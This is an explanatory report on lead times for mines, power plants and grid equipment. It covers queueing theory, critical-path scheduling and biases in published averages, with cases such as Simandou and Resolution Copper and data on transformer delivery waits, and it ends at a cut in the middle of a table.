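# How long it takes to build mines, power plants, grid equipment and factories

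## What is a lead time, and what goes into it?

The lead time of an industrial project is the time from a stated starting event, such as a discovery, a decision or an order, to first output or delivery. For mines, power plants, large transformers and factories, it is usually years long, which limits how quickly a firm or a country can expand heavy industry. A quoted lead time means little unless its start and end events are stated. For example, the Simandou iron ore project in Guinea shipped its first ore in December 2025. *Speech by Chris Aitchison at the Mining Indaba* puts that shipment some thirty years after the deposit was discovered and a little over 18 months after major construction began.

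Mining analysts tend to count from discovery, but they apply that starting point loosely. S&P Global (2026), for example, starts its Simandou timeline with exploration in 1997, giving 28 years. Owners and lenders count from the final investment decision, when the owner commits the money to build. Equipment makers count from the order, and builders from groundbreaking, the start of work on the site. For US power plants, the count often starts with the request to connect to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025) gives 55 months by that count for the typical project built in 2024. At Simandou, the investment decision and the start of major construction were close together. In July 2024, Rio Tinto (2024) announced the approvals that let SimFer, its joint venture with Chinese partners and the Guinean state, pay for its share of a railway and port, and the first shipment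 came about 17 months later.

A lead time depends just as much on where it ends. First output is the first saleable tonne or kilowatt-hour, full output is the rate the owner designed the plant for, and the ramp-up is the period between them. Rio Tinto's *Simandou's first iron ore ship sails from Guinea* puts SimFer's ramp-up to 60 million tonnes a year at about 30 months after commissioning. In the third quarter of 2026 the mine was running at an annual rate of about 10 million tonnes, a sixth of the target, according to Rio Tinto's *Third quarter production results* (2026). A steelmaker who wants the full tonnage would therefore wait more than four years from the start of construction, rather than 18 months.

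### The stages of a project

Most projects pass through much the same stages whatever they produce, although the stages overlap and owners sometimes have to repeat one.

The first stage is search or design. A mining company looks for a deposit, drills it to learn its size and grade, and pays for feasibility studies to work out whether a mine would make money. Manalo (2023), an analyst at the data company S&P Global, found that exploration and studies averaged 11 to 12.4 years, depending on the metal, at mines that had reached production. A factory owner spends this stage choosing a site and designing the plant.

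The owner then needs money and permits for land, water, emissions and waste, and usually pursues both at once. Besides a grid connection, a US power project needs agreements with landowners, land-use permits, buyers for the power, equipment suppliers and financiers, according to the American Public Power Association, reporting Berkeley Lab's data. Lacking one of these can delay the others. For example, a lender may not want to commit to a plant that has no permit. In mining, Manalo (2024) found a lengthening gap between the end of feasibility studies and the start of construction, and attributed it to time spent obtaining finance and construction permits.

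Equipment orders can go in before or after the final investment decision. Ordering early saves time, but the buyer could lose the deposit if the permit never comes. Construction runs from groundbreaking until the plant is physically complete. Commissioning is the testing that follows, first of single machines and then of the whole system. Australian Resources & Investment (2025) reported that Simandou's owners expected to spend several months testing the mine, railway and port together. First output can come before construction ends. SimFer's first ore, according to the same report, would leave through its partner consortium's port because SimFer's own port was still unfinished.

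### Queue time, process time and Little's law

Each of these stages includes process time, when someone is making, building or testing the thing, and queue time, spent waiting for a supplier, an office or a grid operator to begin. Better tools and more workers shorten process time, while queue time depends on how many others are waiting and how fast they are handled.

A simple formula connects the two. Let the backlog be the number of orders a factory has accepted but not yet delivered. Then, on average,

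wait = backlog / rate of output.

Suppose a transformer factory has 120 units on order and delivers 40 a year (the numbers are invented). Its customers wait 120 / 40 = 3 years. If each unit spends six months in production, 20 units are on the factory floor at any moment (40 × 0.5) and the other 100 have not been started. The three years therefore consist of two and a half years of queue time and half a year of process time. If the production time is halved but output stays at 40 a year, the wait falls by three months. If output rises to 60 a year, the wait for the same backlog of 120 falls to two years. If customers order 50 units a year while output stays at 40, the backlog grows by 10 units a year and the wait grows by three months a year.

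The formula is a version of Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961. Queueing theorists write it L = λW, where L is the average number of items in the system, λ is their average arrival rate and W is the average time each spends there. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a proof of a few lines. On a graph of the factory's outstanding orders against time, over a period T that begins and ends with an empty order book, the area A under the curve is the total waiting time of all customers, in order-years. The average backlog is A/T. If N orders arrive, the average wait is A/N and the arrival rate is N/T, and multiplying these gives A/T. Over such a period the factory delivers as many units as customers order, so the output rate can replace the arrival rate in the formula, and managers normally use it that way.

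The proof holds regardless of who is served first. If the backlog and output stay the same, a buyer who pays to move up the line shortens his own wait and lengthens someone else's. Little also stresses that the law is exact as a measurement of what has already happened, not as a forecast. Dividing today's backlog by today's output gives a forecast, which will be wrong if the factory expands or customers cancel.

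Queues form even where capacity exceeds demand, because orders arrive unevenly and some jobs take longer than others. The simplest textbook model has one machine, random arrivals and random job lengths. The average time from arrival to completion is 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the number of jobs the machine can do in a month and λ is the number that arrive. With μ = 1 and λ = 0.8, a job takes five months on average, only one of which is work. If the machine loses a tenth of its capacity, so that μ = 0.9, the average rises to ten months. Krupka (1992) argues in *Time as a Primary System Metric* that in real factories running at around 80% utilisation, which he considers economically sensible, a small loss of capacity lengthens the wait a great deal. Greater variability has the same effect. Keeping waits short therefore requires some idle capacity, which costs money.

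### The critical path

Adding up the stages overstates the length of a project, because many of them run at the same time. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) set out the standard way to account for this, which grew out of work at the chemical company du Pont. The planner lists every job, its duration and the jobs that must finish before it can start. Each job can start as soon as the last of its predecessors ends. Working forward from the first job to the last gives the finishing date, and the longest chain of dependent jobs is the critical path. Any delay to a job on that path delays the whole project by the same amount. Other jobs have total float, the time they can be delayed without delaying the project. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, advises managers to watch "near-critical" jobs as well, whose float is so small that a modest delay uses it up.

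A plant's permits might take 12 months, its building another 14, and installation and testing 4 more. The plant also needs a large power transformer, a custom-built unit that changes voltage on the high-voltage grid. The owner orders it on day one, and it takes 30 months to arrive. The building is ready in month 26, but installation cannot begin without the transformer, so the project ends in month 34.

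| Case | Building ready (month) | Transformer arrives (month) | Project ends (month) | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 26 | 30 | 34 | – |
| Permit time halved | 20 | 30 | 34 | 0 |
| Transformer wait halved | 26 | 15 | 30 | 4 |
| Both halved | 20 | 15 | 24 | 10 |

Halving the permit time does not shorten the project, because the building is ready six months sooner but then stands empty for ten months instead of four, waiting for the transformer. *Cycle Time Formula Revisited* (2019) calls this kind of delay "wait-to-match" time: one part waits for its counterpart at the point of assembly. Halving the transformer wait takes 15 months off the delivery but only 4 off the project, because permits and building together then take longer than the transformer. Halving both saves 10 months, more than the two separate savings added together. A government that speeds up permits may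 therefore have done something useful even if no plant opens earlier, provided transformer makers later deliver faster.

All of this depends on when the owner orders the transformer. If the owner waits for the permits first, the transformer arrives in month 42 and the project ends in month 46. Halving the permit time then saves the full six months, because the order can go out that much sooner. The permit stage is equally long in both cases, so you can't tell from its length alone how much permits delay a project.

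A plan should list waiting as a separate job, as Kelley and Walker did for the delivery of materials, drawings or authorised funds. GAO's *Common Barriers to a Valid Critical Path* explains that if a schedule shows a document review or a delivery only as a blank gap, managers see the neighbouring job as the cause of delay and try to speed up that job instead.

Kelley and Walker also gave each job a "crash duration", the shortest time it could take at any price. In their example, a planner may want to put ten men on a job that has room for only five. Until a job reaches its crash duration, shortening it generally costs more. Money therefore shortens a project only if the owner spends it on jobs on the critical path, and only until those jobs reach their crash durations or another chain of jobs becomes the longest.

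### Two traps in averages

Many published lead times are averages over finished projects. They leave out projects that are still waiting or were abandoned, which can change the average greatly. In 2023 Manalo reported that US mines took an average of 13 years from discovery to production, shorter than in Australia or Canada. That average covered three mines, and he warned that the US ranking could easily fall once projects then unfinished entered the sample. A year later S&P Global (2024) included unbuilt projects, assumed they would start producing by 2030, and put the US average at almost 29 years, the second longest in the world. Manalo (2025) then arrived at 19.1 years in *From 6 years to 18 years*. These estimates differ mainly because they cover different mines.

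Including unbuilt projects in an average lead time means guessing when they will open, and the average still leaves out cancelled projects. Manalo (2026), in *From Discovery to Delay*, found an average of 14 years for 203 operating mines and nearly 30 for 29 mines not yet in operation, or 16 for all 232. He dropped the Loma Larga gold project in Ecuador after the government revoked its environmental licence. A cancelled mine has no lead time, so the average excludes the worst outcome for anyone counting on the metal.

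A safer method is to follow every project that started in a given period and report what share has finished. Berkeley Lab does this for the US grid. The American Public Power Association reports that 13% of the generating capacity that requested a connection between 2000 and 2020 was operating by the end of 2025, and that developers had withdrawn 75%. The 55 months quoted earlier therefore applies to only a small minority of what developers proposed. Many of the withdrawn projects probably failed for reasons other than the wait, so the 75% doesn't measure the damage done by queues.

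The sample window can mislead even when every project in it is finished. Manalo's 2025 study found an average lead time of 17.8 years for mines that opened in 2020–24, nearly three times the figure for the 1990s. His 2026 update, which makes a similar comparison with the 1990s, includes only mines that were both discovered and opened between 1990 and 2025. This limits the lead time of a mine that opened in 1999 to nine years but allows up to 34 years for one that opened in 2024, so the average for the 1990s has to be low.

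Suppose, for example, that half of all mines have always taken 6 years to open and the other half 20. In a sample that begins with discoveries in 1990, every mine that opened before 2010 took 6 years, and those that opened later average 13, so lead times seem to have doubled although nothing has changed. Sorting the same mines by year of discovery makes lead times seem to have fallen, because only the fast mines among the deposits found after 2005 have opened by 2025.

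Still, some of the reported rise is probably real. In Manalo's 2024 study, which includes mines discovered in the 1980s, the average lead time rose from 12.7 years for mines that opened in 2005–09 to 17.9 years for those that opened in 2020–23. Including earlier discoveries reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, and the reported near-tripling since the 1990s is too steep to accept as it stands.

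## How long does it take to open a mine?

A metal mine takes about 16 years on average to get from discovery to production, and construction takes just over two of those years. Companies spend the rest drilling, doing studies, applying for permits, raising money and sometimes waiting for metal prices to rise.

### From the first drill hole to a finished mine

The analysts who compile these averages date a discovery from a drilling result. S&P Global's *New major copper discoveries remain scarce; late-stage assets drive growth* (2025) uses the first drilling programme that found potentially profitable mineralisation. At that point the company knows metal is present but has little idea how much. It drills more holes, closer together, and sends the rock cores to a laboratory to measure the grade (the share of metal in the rock). Each season's results help geologists decide where to drill in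 the next, so a company can't compress the work into a single year by hiring more rigs.

Geologists then make a resource estimate. They divide the ground into blocks, estimate the grade of each from the nearest holes and add up the metal. A block 100 metres long, 100 metres wide and 10 metres high contains 270,000 tonnes of rock if a cubic metre weighs 2.7 tonnes. At a grade of 0.5%, that is 1,350 tonnes of copper. The grade between holes is less certain the further apart they are. The reporting codes for mining companies sort resources into inferred, indicated and measured, in rising order of confidence.

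Engineers usually do three studies. In the scoping study, they make a rough estimate of whether a mine could be profitable. In the prefeasibility study, they compare mining methods and plant designs. In the feasibility study, they settle on one design and estimate its cost accurately enough for lenders. The company may have to do more drilling or ore testing after any of these studies.

Permit work overlaps with the studies. Breakthrough Institute's *Getting Critical Minerals Right* divides the US process into gaining access to the land, winning approval for the mine plan and collecting operating permits, such as those for explosives and wastewater. The company can build once it has its permits and funding. Contractors strip away the rock above the ore for an open pit, or sink shafts or dig tunnels for an underground mine. Both kinds of mine need a processing plant, somewhere to store tailings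 (the ground-up waste), water, power and a road or railway.

*Mine development times* (Bonakdarpour, Hoffman and Rajan, 2024) breaks down the average development time for 127 mines that opened between 2002 and 2023. The figures are in years, and the small mismatch for zinc is due to rounding.

| Metal (number of mines) | Exploration and studies | From studies to construction | Construction | Total |
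|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold (70) | 11.9 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 15.2 |
| Copper (34) | 12.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 16.2 |
| Nickel (13) | 11.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 17.5 |
| Zinc (9) | 11.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 15.8 |
| All mines (127) | 11.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 15.7 |

Construction makes up 15% of the total, so halving construction time would shorten the average lead time by only about 14 months. The long first stage is harder to interpret because it includes any years in which the owner did no work, and it doesn't separate drilling from permit applications. The average lead time may therefore be much longer than the work required.

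### Differences by metal, country and design

Individual mines vary far more than the averages for each metal, from 6 to 32 years in the same sample (Manalo, 2023). Gold deposits tend to be either small, rich and underground, needing little infrastructure, or large and near the surface, where exploration is simpler. Copper companies have recently been developing deep, low-grade deposits, which take a lot of drilling to define.

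Nickel mines have the shortest exploration stage but take the longest overall, partly because of trouble raising money. The Celestial mine in the Philippines took 29 years, including 12 between the end of its feasibility studies and first production, as it changed hands several times and its owners struggled to raise capital. The Goro mine in New Caledonia took 28 years, with similar problems and local protests. The sample has only 13 nickel mines, so these two raise the average a lot.

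Canada had the most mines of the countries that pushed the average up. Its 11 mines took nearly 26 months longer than the world average to get from discovery to the end of feasibility studies, but less than three months longer to build. Manalo reports that many people in the industry blame Canada's overlapping federal and provincial reviews. He also notes that Canada's deposits differ from those in Africa, where mines open sooner, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regulation.

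Open-pit mines took almost five months longer than underground ones. They were slightly quicker to build but spent longer in studies and permitting. The five-month difference is weak evidence that the type of mine matters, because half the underground mines are in Canada, Australia and the US, while open pits predominate in most other countries.

### Have lead times really risen fivefold?

The averages in Manalo's July 2026 study, 14 years for the 203 operating mines and nearly 30 for the 29 unbuilt projects, are consistent with the combined figure of 16:

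(203 × 14 + 29 × 30) / 232 = 3,712 / 232 = 16.

The unbuilt projects are an eighth of the sample and add two years to the average.

Manalo also describes the 30 years as five times the lead time of the 1990s, which implies that mines then took about six years. But the study admits only discoveries since 1990, which, as noted earlier, limits such mines to nine years. A short calculation gives the average that this rule would produce if lead times had never changed. Suppose that they have always ranged from 6 to 32 years, as in the 2023 sample, and that six, seven, eight and nine years are equally common. A six-year mine opens before 2000 if its discovery falls in any of the four years from 1990 to 1993. For a seven-year mine there are three such years, for an eight-year mine two, and for a nine-year mine only 1990 itself. The average for the 1990s is then

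(4 × 6 + 3 × 7 + 2 × 8 + 1 × 9) / 10 = 7 years.

All the slower mines open later. By 2022, even a mine that took 32 years to open can appear in the sample, and the average for new mines approaches the true average of about 16 years. The sampling rule alone would produce an average close to the six years reported for the 1990s.

Comparing unbuilt projects with finished mines exaggerates the rise further. Projects that moved quickly have already opened, so those still unbuilt are almost bound to be slow. A deposit found in 1990 that might open as a mine in 2030 counts as taking 40 years. The fivefold increase therefore doesn't show how much longer a new mine takes today.

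The 2024 update includes older discoveries, so this bias affects it less. The average lead time was 12.7 years for mines that opened in 2005–09 and 17.9 years for those that opened in 2020–23. For the periods in between, the investment site Crux Investor relays averages of 16.4 years for 2010–14 and 17.5 years for 2015–19. If the update kept the 2023 sample's starting point of 1980, mines that opened from 2010 onwards could show lead times of 30 years or more, so the limit hardly affected them. Their average still rose by a year and a half between 2010–14 and 2020–23.

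The earlier jump of 3.7 years is harder to judge. Mines in the data that opened in 2005–09 could have lead times of at most 25 to 29 years, so the slowest mines were missing from the data. If a tenth of all mines take about 29 years, leaving them out would lower an average of 16 years by roughly 1.4 years, which would still leave more than two years of the jump unexplained. Manalo (2024) attributes part of the rise to a longer phase of exploration, permitting and studies. Lead times probably did increase by a few years.

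### The 29-year American average

The US average of almost 29 years combines three operating mines, which averaged 13 years, with ten unbuilt projects. Those ten must therefore average about 34:

(13 × 29 − 3 × 13) / 10 = 33.8.

Canada's 11 operating mines average 16 years, and the average rises to 27 when its 19 unbuilt projects are included. The same calculation therefore gives about 33 years for the unbuilt projects, which makes them about as old as those in the US. The US ranks below Canada because ten of its 13 entries are unbuilt, compared with 19 of Canada's 30. The larger unbuilt share is a sign of how few mines have opened in the US, which is a different problem from slow development.

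The ages of the unbuilt projects also depend on S&P's assumption that a mine will start in 2030 if its owner has given no date, as with Resolution in Arizona and Pebble in Alaska. Bonakdarpour and colleagues call the assumption optimistic, and some of the projects may never open. One of the oldest entries, a Nevada lithium deposit, dates from 1978, 13 years before lithium-ion batteries went on sale, so for many of the years counted, its owners had little reason to build a mine. Dropping it would lower the US average by about a year and a half.

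The National Mining Association, the US industry's lobby, supported the study and agreed on its scope, though S&P says the association supplied no data or substantive input. The association's president blamed the permitting and legal systems for the full three decades in *New Report Finds, Compared with Global Competitors, U.S. Has Abysmal Record*. The study does not support that, because even the US mines that opened took 13 years, and exploration and studies alone averaged almost 12 years worldwide.

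Little criticism of the 29-year average has been published, and S&P Global does not seem to have replied to any. The Breakthrough Institute had earlier made a related objection to claims that US mine permits typically take seven to ten years. It found that 37 environmental impact statements for mining projects, the most demanding type of federal review, took a median of four years. Three-quarters took 5.7 years or less, and the longest took 11. These figures exclude any preparation before the agency announced the review, but they are well short of three decades.

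In 2025, Manalo gave a figure of 19.1 years for the US, compared with a world average of 15.5. This gap of three or four years is easier to believe than one based mostly on assumed opening dates, though both are based on a small number of American mines.

### Resolution: 31 years and no investment decision

Rio Tinto (55%) and BHP (45%) own Resolution, a copper deposit near Superior, Arizona. It was discovered in 1995 and lies at least a kilometre underground, partly beneath Oak Flat, a site sacred to Apache people. The federal government owned the land above the ore, so the companies needed a land exchange. Their supporters in Congress began introducing bills for one in 2005, and Congress passed a version in December 2014.

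The exchange then took another 11 years. Federal agencies withdrew and paused approvals, and tribal and conservation groups sued. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, temporarily blocked the transfer. On 13 March 2026 it ruled for the government and the company. Three days later, according to USDA (2026), the Forest Service completed the exchange and issued its final decision on the project. Resolution received about 2,400 acres and gave up more than 5,400 elsewhere.

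Opponents asked the court to reconsider, and it refused on 29 September. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Appeals Court Declines to Reconsider Oak Flat Land Transfer* (2026) quotes one of the group's campaigners promising to pursue "every legal avenue available". The company still needs Arizona permits for water, air and tailings, and approval of its detailed mine plan.

Resolution Copper is not yet ready to build in any case. The Northern Miner's *Resolution Copper clears land hurdle after years-long legal fight* reports that the project has spent more than $2 billion without producing any metal. In *Resolution Copper completes historic land exchange*, Rio Tinto announced about $500 million more over two years for surface drilling, early underground work, payments to support tribes and local communities, and the costs of the exchange. In August 2026 Resolution Copper awarded contracts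 worth about $110 million to a drilling firm and an underground contractor (Resolution Copper, 2026). Most recently, in November, Rio Tinto approved $144 million for work that includes feasibility studies and final engineering for equipment in the shafts (Smith, 2026, *Rio Tinto approves $144 million investment to advance Resolution Copper project*). BHP's *Resolution Copper reaches major milestone with completion of federal land exchange* (2026) describes the technical work as preparation for future investment decisions, so the owners have not yet committed the money to build the mine.

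Rio Tinto's copper chief now expects production as late as the mid-2030s. On that schedule the mine will have taken about 40 years: 19 before Congress passed the law, 11 to carry out the exchange and about nine still to come. Those last nine years, which follow the main federal approval, are mostly for studies, state permits and construction. Some of that work could have happened earlier without the dispute, which delayed engineering as well as the permit because the companies needed the land to advance the project. Nobody can say exactly how many years the dispute added.

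### Simandou: decades of dispute, a few years of building

At Simandou the main obstacles were disputes over who owned the deposit and who would pay for a railway. Rio Tinto began exploring in 1997 and obtained a mining concession in 2006, which is an ordinary pace for a deposit of that size. In 2008 Guinea's government took the northern half from Rio Tinto and gave it to BSG Resources, a company controlled by the businessman Beny Steinmetz. In 2010 the Brazilian miner Vale agreed to buy 51% of BSG's Guinean business for $2.5 billion. Rio Tinto paid the government $700 million in 2011 to secure its rights to the southern half.

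The government cancelled BSG's rights in 2014, after an inquiry concluded that the company had obtained them through corruption, which BSG denied. Iron ore fell below $40 a tonne the following year, and in 2016 Rio Tinto agreed to sell its stake to its Chinese partner Chinalco, but the deal lapsed two years later. The government did not choose a new owner for the northern half until 2019, when it picked a consortium led by the Singaporean shipping company Winning. The ore is more than 600 kilometres by rail from the port, and no one was likely to finance a railway that long while ownership of half the deposit was in doubt.

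The consortium started on the railway in 2021. Guinea's military government stopped work in 2022 until the owners agreed to share the railway and port, and the first ore left in December 2025. Rio Tinto counts 18 months of major construction, but the physical work took longer because its partners had begun earlier. Including the stoppages, building the mine, the port and a railway across Guinea took less than five of the 28 years since exploration began. An agreement on ownership and the railway in 2008 might have saved more than a decade, far more than faster construction could have.

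### How often is the permit the problem?

A company with every permit may still choose not to build its mine, because small changes in price have a large effect on what a mine is worth. Suppose a copper mine costs $1 billion to build and would produce 50,000 tonnes a year for 20 years, at a cost of $5,000 a tonne (the numbers are invented). If copper sells for $7,000 a tonne, the mine earns $100 million a year. To investors who want a 10% annual return, those earnings are worth about $850 million, less than the mine costs to build. If the price is one-seventh higher, at $8,000, the earnings are worth nearly $1.3 billion, and the mine becomes a good investment. An owner who expects such a rise has reason to wait.

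*Does regulation delay mines?* (2024) examined the 27 mines in British Columbia that had passed environmental assessment since 1995 and were due to open by 2022. It compared the opening date in each company's application with what happened, and searched company reports and news coverage for the reasons given. Seven mines opened on time, seven opened late, and the other 13 had not operated by April 2024.

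A clear reason was available for 15 of the 20 delayed or unopened projects, and regulation was a factor in three of those. One of the three, the Red Chris copper and gold mine, opened in 2015 instead of 2007 after court challenges to the government's review. Prices and other economic problems were the most common cause. The owners of Galore Creek stopped construction in 2007 as costs rose, the owners of Ruby Creek stopped construction during the financial crisis of 2008, and the owner of Kitsault blamed a fall in the price of molybdenum.

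This is good evidence that approval alone doesn't get a mine built, but weaker evidence that permitting doesn't delay mines. The count starts after the environmental assessment, so it omits the years companies spent obtaining it. The sample also includes coal mines and gravel quarries, and owners may prefer to blame the market rather than their own engineering.

Manalo's 2026 study, by contrast, names permitting problems and revoked permits as the main cause of delay for mines due to open from 2026 onwards, but it gives no count of causes. His earlier studies include mines that were clearly delayed by a lack of finance. The feasibility study for the Bystrinskoye copper mine in Russia was finished in 2011, but the mine opened only in 2018, 32 years after discovery, because its public and private backers were slow to secure funds.

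Most idle copper deposits are not ready for construction. S&P Global counts 258 major copper discoveries between 1990 and 2024, of which 162 are not in production. Owners have yet to complete feasibility studies for 134 of those 162, and only 17 have reached construction. Some owners are surely putting off an expensive study because they expect trouble with permits, while others doubt that the ore would be profitable. The count doesn't distinguish between these reasons, but it does show that most of these mines could not open soon even if governments approved them all tomorrow.

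### Expanding a mine that already exists

Companies can avoid much of the wait by expanding a mine they already run. They know the ore, they have a road and a power line, and they often hold the land. S&P Global reports that the industry has favoured deposits at or near existing mines since 2007. The search for entirely new deposits received a quarter of exploration spending in 2024 and 2025, a record low. Explorers made six major copper discoveries from 2020 to 2024.

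No average comparable to the 16 years exists for expansions. The 2023 S&P study left out some satellite mines because they would use existing infrastructure, so its averages omit some faster ways to add output. Individual cases suggest that a large project takes three to four years from approval to first production. BHP approved a new processing plant at its Spence copper mine in Chile in August 2017 and produced the first copper from it in December 2020. Teck, a Canadian company, approved a much larger expansion of Quebrada Blanca, also in Chile, in December 2018 and produced its first copper in March 2023, after the pandemic interrupted construction. Problems with storing tailings then held output below the design rate for years.

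These projects took no less time to build than the average new mine in S&P's sample. The owner saves time before construction by not having to repeat all of the exploration and studies, which take a decade or more.

Restarting an idle mine can be faster still. MP Materials bought the closed Mountain Pass rare earth mine in California in July 2017 and restarted production in early 2018, because the pit and much of the plant were already there. In British Columbia, eight of the 27 approved mines were in "care and maintenance" in April 2024, meaning their owners had suspended construction or production but kept the site. Three of the eight had produced before and could perhaps restart quickly if prices rose, but the other five had never operated and would still need to be built.

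## Why do large transformers and gas turbines take years to deliver?

Large power transformers take about two and a half years to arrive on average, and buyers of large gas turbines are already reserving deliveries for 2031. Most of the wait is time in the queue, because manufacturers have years of orders to work through and have been slow to build factories that might stand idle once demand falls.

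### Building a large power transformer

A transformer consists of coils of wire, called windings, around a shared steel core. Alternating current in one winding magnetises the core back and forth, and the changing magnetic field produces a voltage in the other winding. If the second winding has ten times as many turns as the first, its voltage is ten times as high. Power plants typically generate at around 20,000 volts, and a generator step-up transformer raises this to up to several hundred thousand volts for the grid. At the higher voltage, the same power needs less current, so the lines lose less energy as heat.

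Small transformers come in standard sizes, but manufacturers design most large ones for a single site. The buyer specifies the voltages, capacity, acceptable energy losses and often a weight limit, since a large unit can weigh several hundred tonnes and local roads and railways must be able to carry it. Engineers draw up a design, the buyer checks it, and the manufacturer orders parts that may fit no other transformer. Manufacturers can therefore rarely stockpile large units when demand is low.

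A transformer's core is a stack of thousands of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel. Steel mills roll and heat it so that its crystals line up in one direction, along which it magnetises easily. Ordinary steel would waste far more energy. An insulating coating on each sheet stops stray currents from circulating through the core.

A transformer's windings are mostly copper wrapped in paper. A machine turns a cylinder while a worker guides the conductor onto it by hand and sets the spacers between turns. One large winding can take weeks, and a mistake in a single turn may cause a short circuit years later.

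Workers then fit the windings over the core and dry the assembly with heat in a vacuum, because moisture in the paper weakens the insulation. They lower it into a steel tank, fit the bushings (the insulated terminals that carry current through the tank wall) and fill the tank with oil, which insulates and cools the windings. Finally, engineers test the transformer at voltages well above its normal level, including pulses that imitate lightning. If it fails, workers have to take it apart, which can delay delivery by months.

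Designing a transformer, getting the parts and building it takes less than a year in total. *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, by Chopra and Boucher of the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, puts the average lead time at around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. The 50 weeks covered all of this work and any queue at the time. Unless the work itself has become much slower, buyers in 2024 spent at least 70 of the 120 weeks waiting for parts or a place on the production line.

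### How long buyers wait

Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* reports that Wood Mackenzie's survey for the second quarter of 2025 found average delivery times of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up transformers. The International Energy Agency's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures*, which draws on a survey of industry leaders, says large power transformers took up to four years, twice as long as in 2021. *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid*, an opinion article by the company president Dunlop (2026), also cites a figure of four years, from the consultancy PwC.

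These estimates are upper limits, not averages. Chopra and Boucher had already reported a range of 80 to 210 weeks (about four years) for large units, so the higher estimates don't show that waits have lengthened or shortened since 2024. Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (2026) reports that some orders still take more than three years.

| Equipment | Lead time | Period | Source |
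|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, average | about 50 weeks | 2021 | Chopra and Boucher |
| Transformers, average | 120 weeks | 2024 | Chopra and Boucher |
| Power transformers, average | 128 weeks | mid-2025 | Power Magazine |
| Generator step-up transformers, average | 144 weeks | mid-2025 | Power Magazine |
| Switchgear, average | 44 weeks | mid-2025 | Power Magazine |
| Cables | 2 to 3 years | IEA survey | IEA |
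| Direct-current cables | over 5 years | IEA survey | IEA |

Grid companies use direct-current cables to carry power over long distances, and offshore wind farms have added to the demand for undersea ones. Switchgear, which disconnects and protects parts of the grid, arrives sooner. A buyer who gets a transformer quickly may still have to wait for cables or switchgear.

Patrick Tarver, a broker who sells transformers from manufacturers in several countries, disputes that there is a shortage. He told Power Magazine that he could deliver a transformer within 12 to 14 months of the buyer approving the drawings, and he blames utilities for keeping unfamiliar manufacturers off their lists of approved suppliers. Tarver earns a margin of 12% to 15% on what he sells, so he has a reason to say this, and his estimate excludes the design work. But it is plausible, because it is close to the average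 for 2021 and some manufacturers surely have shorter queues than others. Those queues would grow, though, if many utilities started buying from unfamiliar manufacturers.

### Why supply has not caught up

US demand for power transformers rose 119% between 2019 and 2025, according to Wood Mackenzie's figures in Power Magazine, and demand for generator step-up units rose 274%. Data centres and new factories need more power, and utilities are replacing transformers that have passed their design life of 35 to 40 years. The shift to solar power adds to demand because a plant's transformer has to handle its maximum output, even if the plant rarely reaches it. To generate the same electricity over a year, a solar farm that averages 25% of its maximum output needs 2.4 times as much transformer capacity as a gas plant that averages 60%.

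Manufacturers have met part of the growth in demand. Wood Mackenzie estimated that the supply of power transformers fell 30% short of US demand in 2025. If demand grew 119% from 2019 to 2025, supply in 2025 was about 53% above 2019 demand.

The same figures suggest the shortfall is smaller than it sounds. Unfilled demand of 66 is 43% of a year's supply, which should add about 22 weeks to the wait every year. But the average wait rose by only eight weeks between 2024 and mid-2025. Either many would-be buyers never ordered, or the estimate of 30% is too high.

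The supply of core steel is one obstacle to faster growth in transformer production. Only one US mill makes it, according to *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026). Chopra and Boucher explain that steelmakers cut production during the pandemic because they expected demand for transformers to fall, and the steel's price then almost doubled. Dunlop wrote in October 2026 that the mills were at capacity.

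Bushings can also delay a transformer. High-voltage bushings have lead times of about two years, so a manufacturer that orders them only after the buyer approves the drawings can't finish the transformer in less time than that, even if its production line is empty. Manufacturers can avoid this delay by ordering common types in advance.

Factories also need trained winders and a high-voltage hall where every large transformer is tested. The hall is expensive to build and can handle only a few units at a time, so once it is nearly full, hiring more winders won't raise output. A transformer that fails its test then delays those behind it, and the wait grows quickly, as it does for any machine running close to capacity.

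Manufacturers could build more test halls and train more people, but this is risky because a transformer factory can take decades to earn back its cost. Chopra and Boucher argue that established manufacturers have little reason to take that risk while their production slots are full and their margins are high. US power transformer prices have risen 77% since 2019. A manufacturer that doubled its output might sell the extra units at lower prices, and then have too much capacity when orders fell.

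High prices ration the limited supply. Yury Dvorkin, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University, expects manufacturers to serve whoever pays the highest premium, which will often be a data-centre company rather than a small utility. He says utilities pass such premiums on to households (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). The premiums shorten the average wait only if manufacturers use the money to expand.

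### The Johns Hopkins study

Yao and Dvorkin tried to estimate how far equipment shortages could hold back the US grid by 2030. Manufacturers rarely publish what their factories can produce, so the researchers used the supply of metals as a substitute (*Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, *Cell Reports Sustainability*, November 2026).

Each gigawatt (GW) of new generating capacity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, needs 5.67 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) of transformers. A GVA is the unit of transformer capacity and is roughly equal to a gigawatt. The total is several times the generating capacity because electricity passes through several transformers on its way to a customer. It includes 1.1 GVA of step-up transformers, 2.25 GVA for the transmission grid and 2.32 GVA for local distribution.

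Replacements come on top of this. Yao and Dvorkin assume that the probability of a transformer failing by age t is

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/α)^β].

The parameter α sets the typical lifetime, and β determines how closely failures cluster around it. With the main values, 49.6 years for α and 4.6 for β, half of all transformers fail by age 46. Under harsher operating conditions, half fail by age 39. Applying these probabilities to the transformers installed in each past year gives the number of replacements needed in each future year.

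Yao and Dvorkin then calculated how much metal the equipment would require. A typical grid transformer contains 1,030 tons of steel and 66 tons of copper per GVA. They used data on past trade between industries to estimate how much of each metal equipment makers could obtain. Their model supplies every type of equipment in proportion when possible, and otherwise gives priority to grid transformers.

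| Case | Shortage of grid transformers in 2030 | Shortage of all grid equipment in 2030 |
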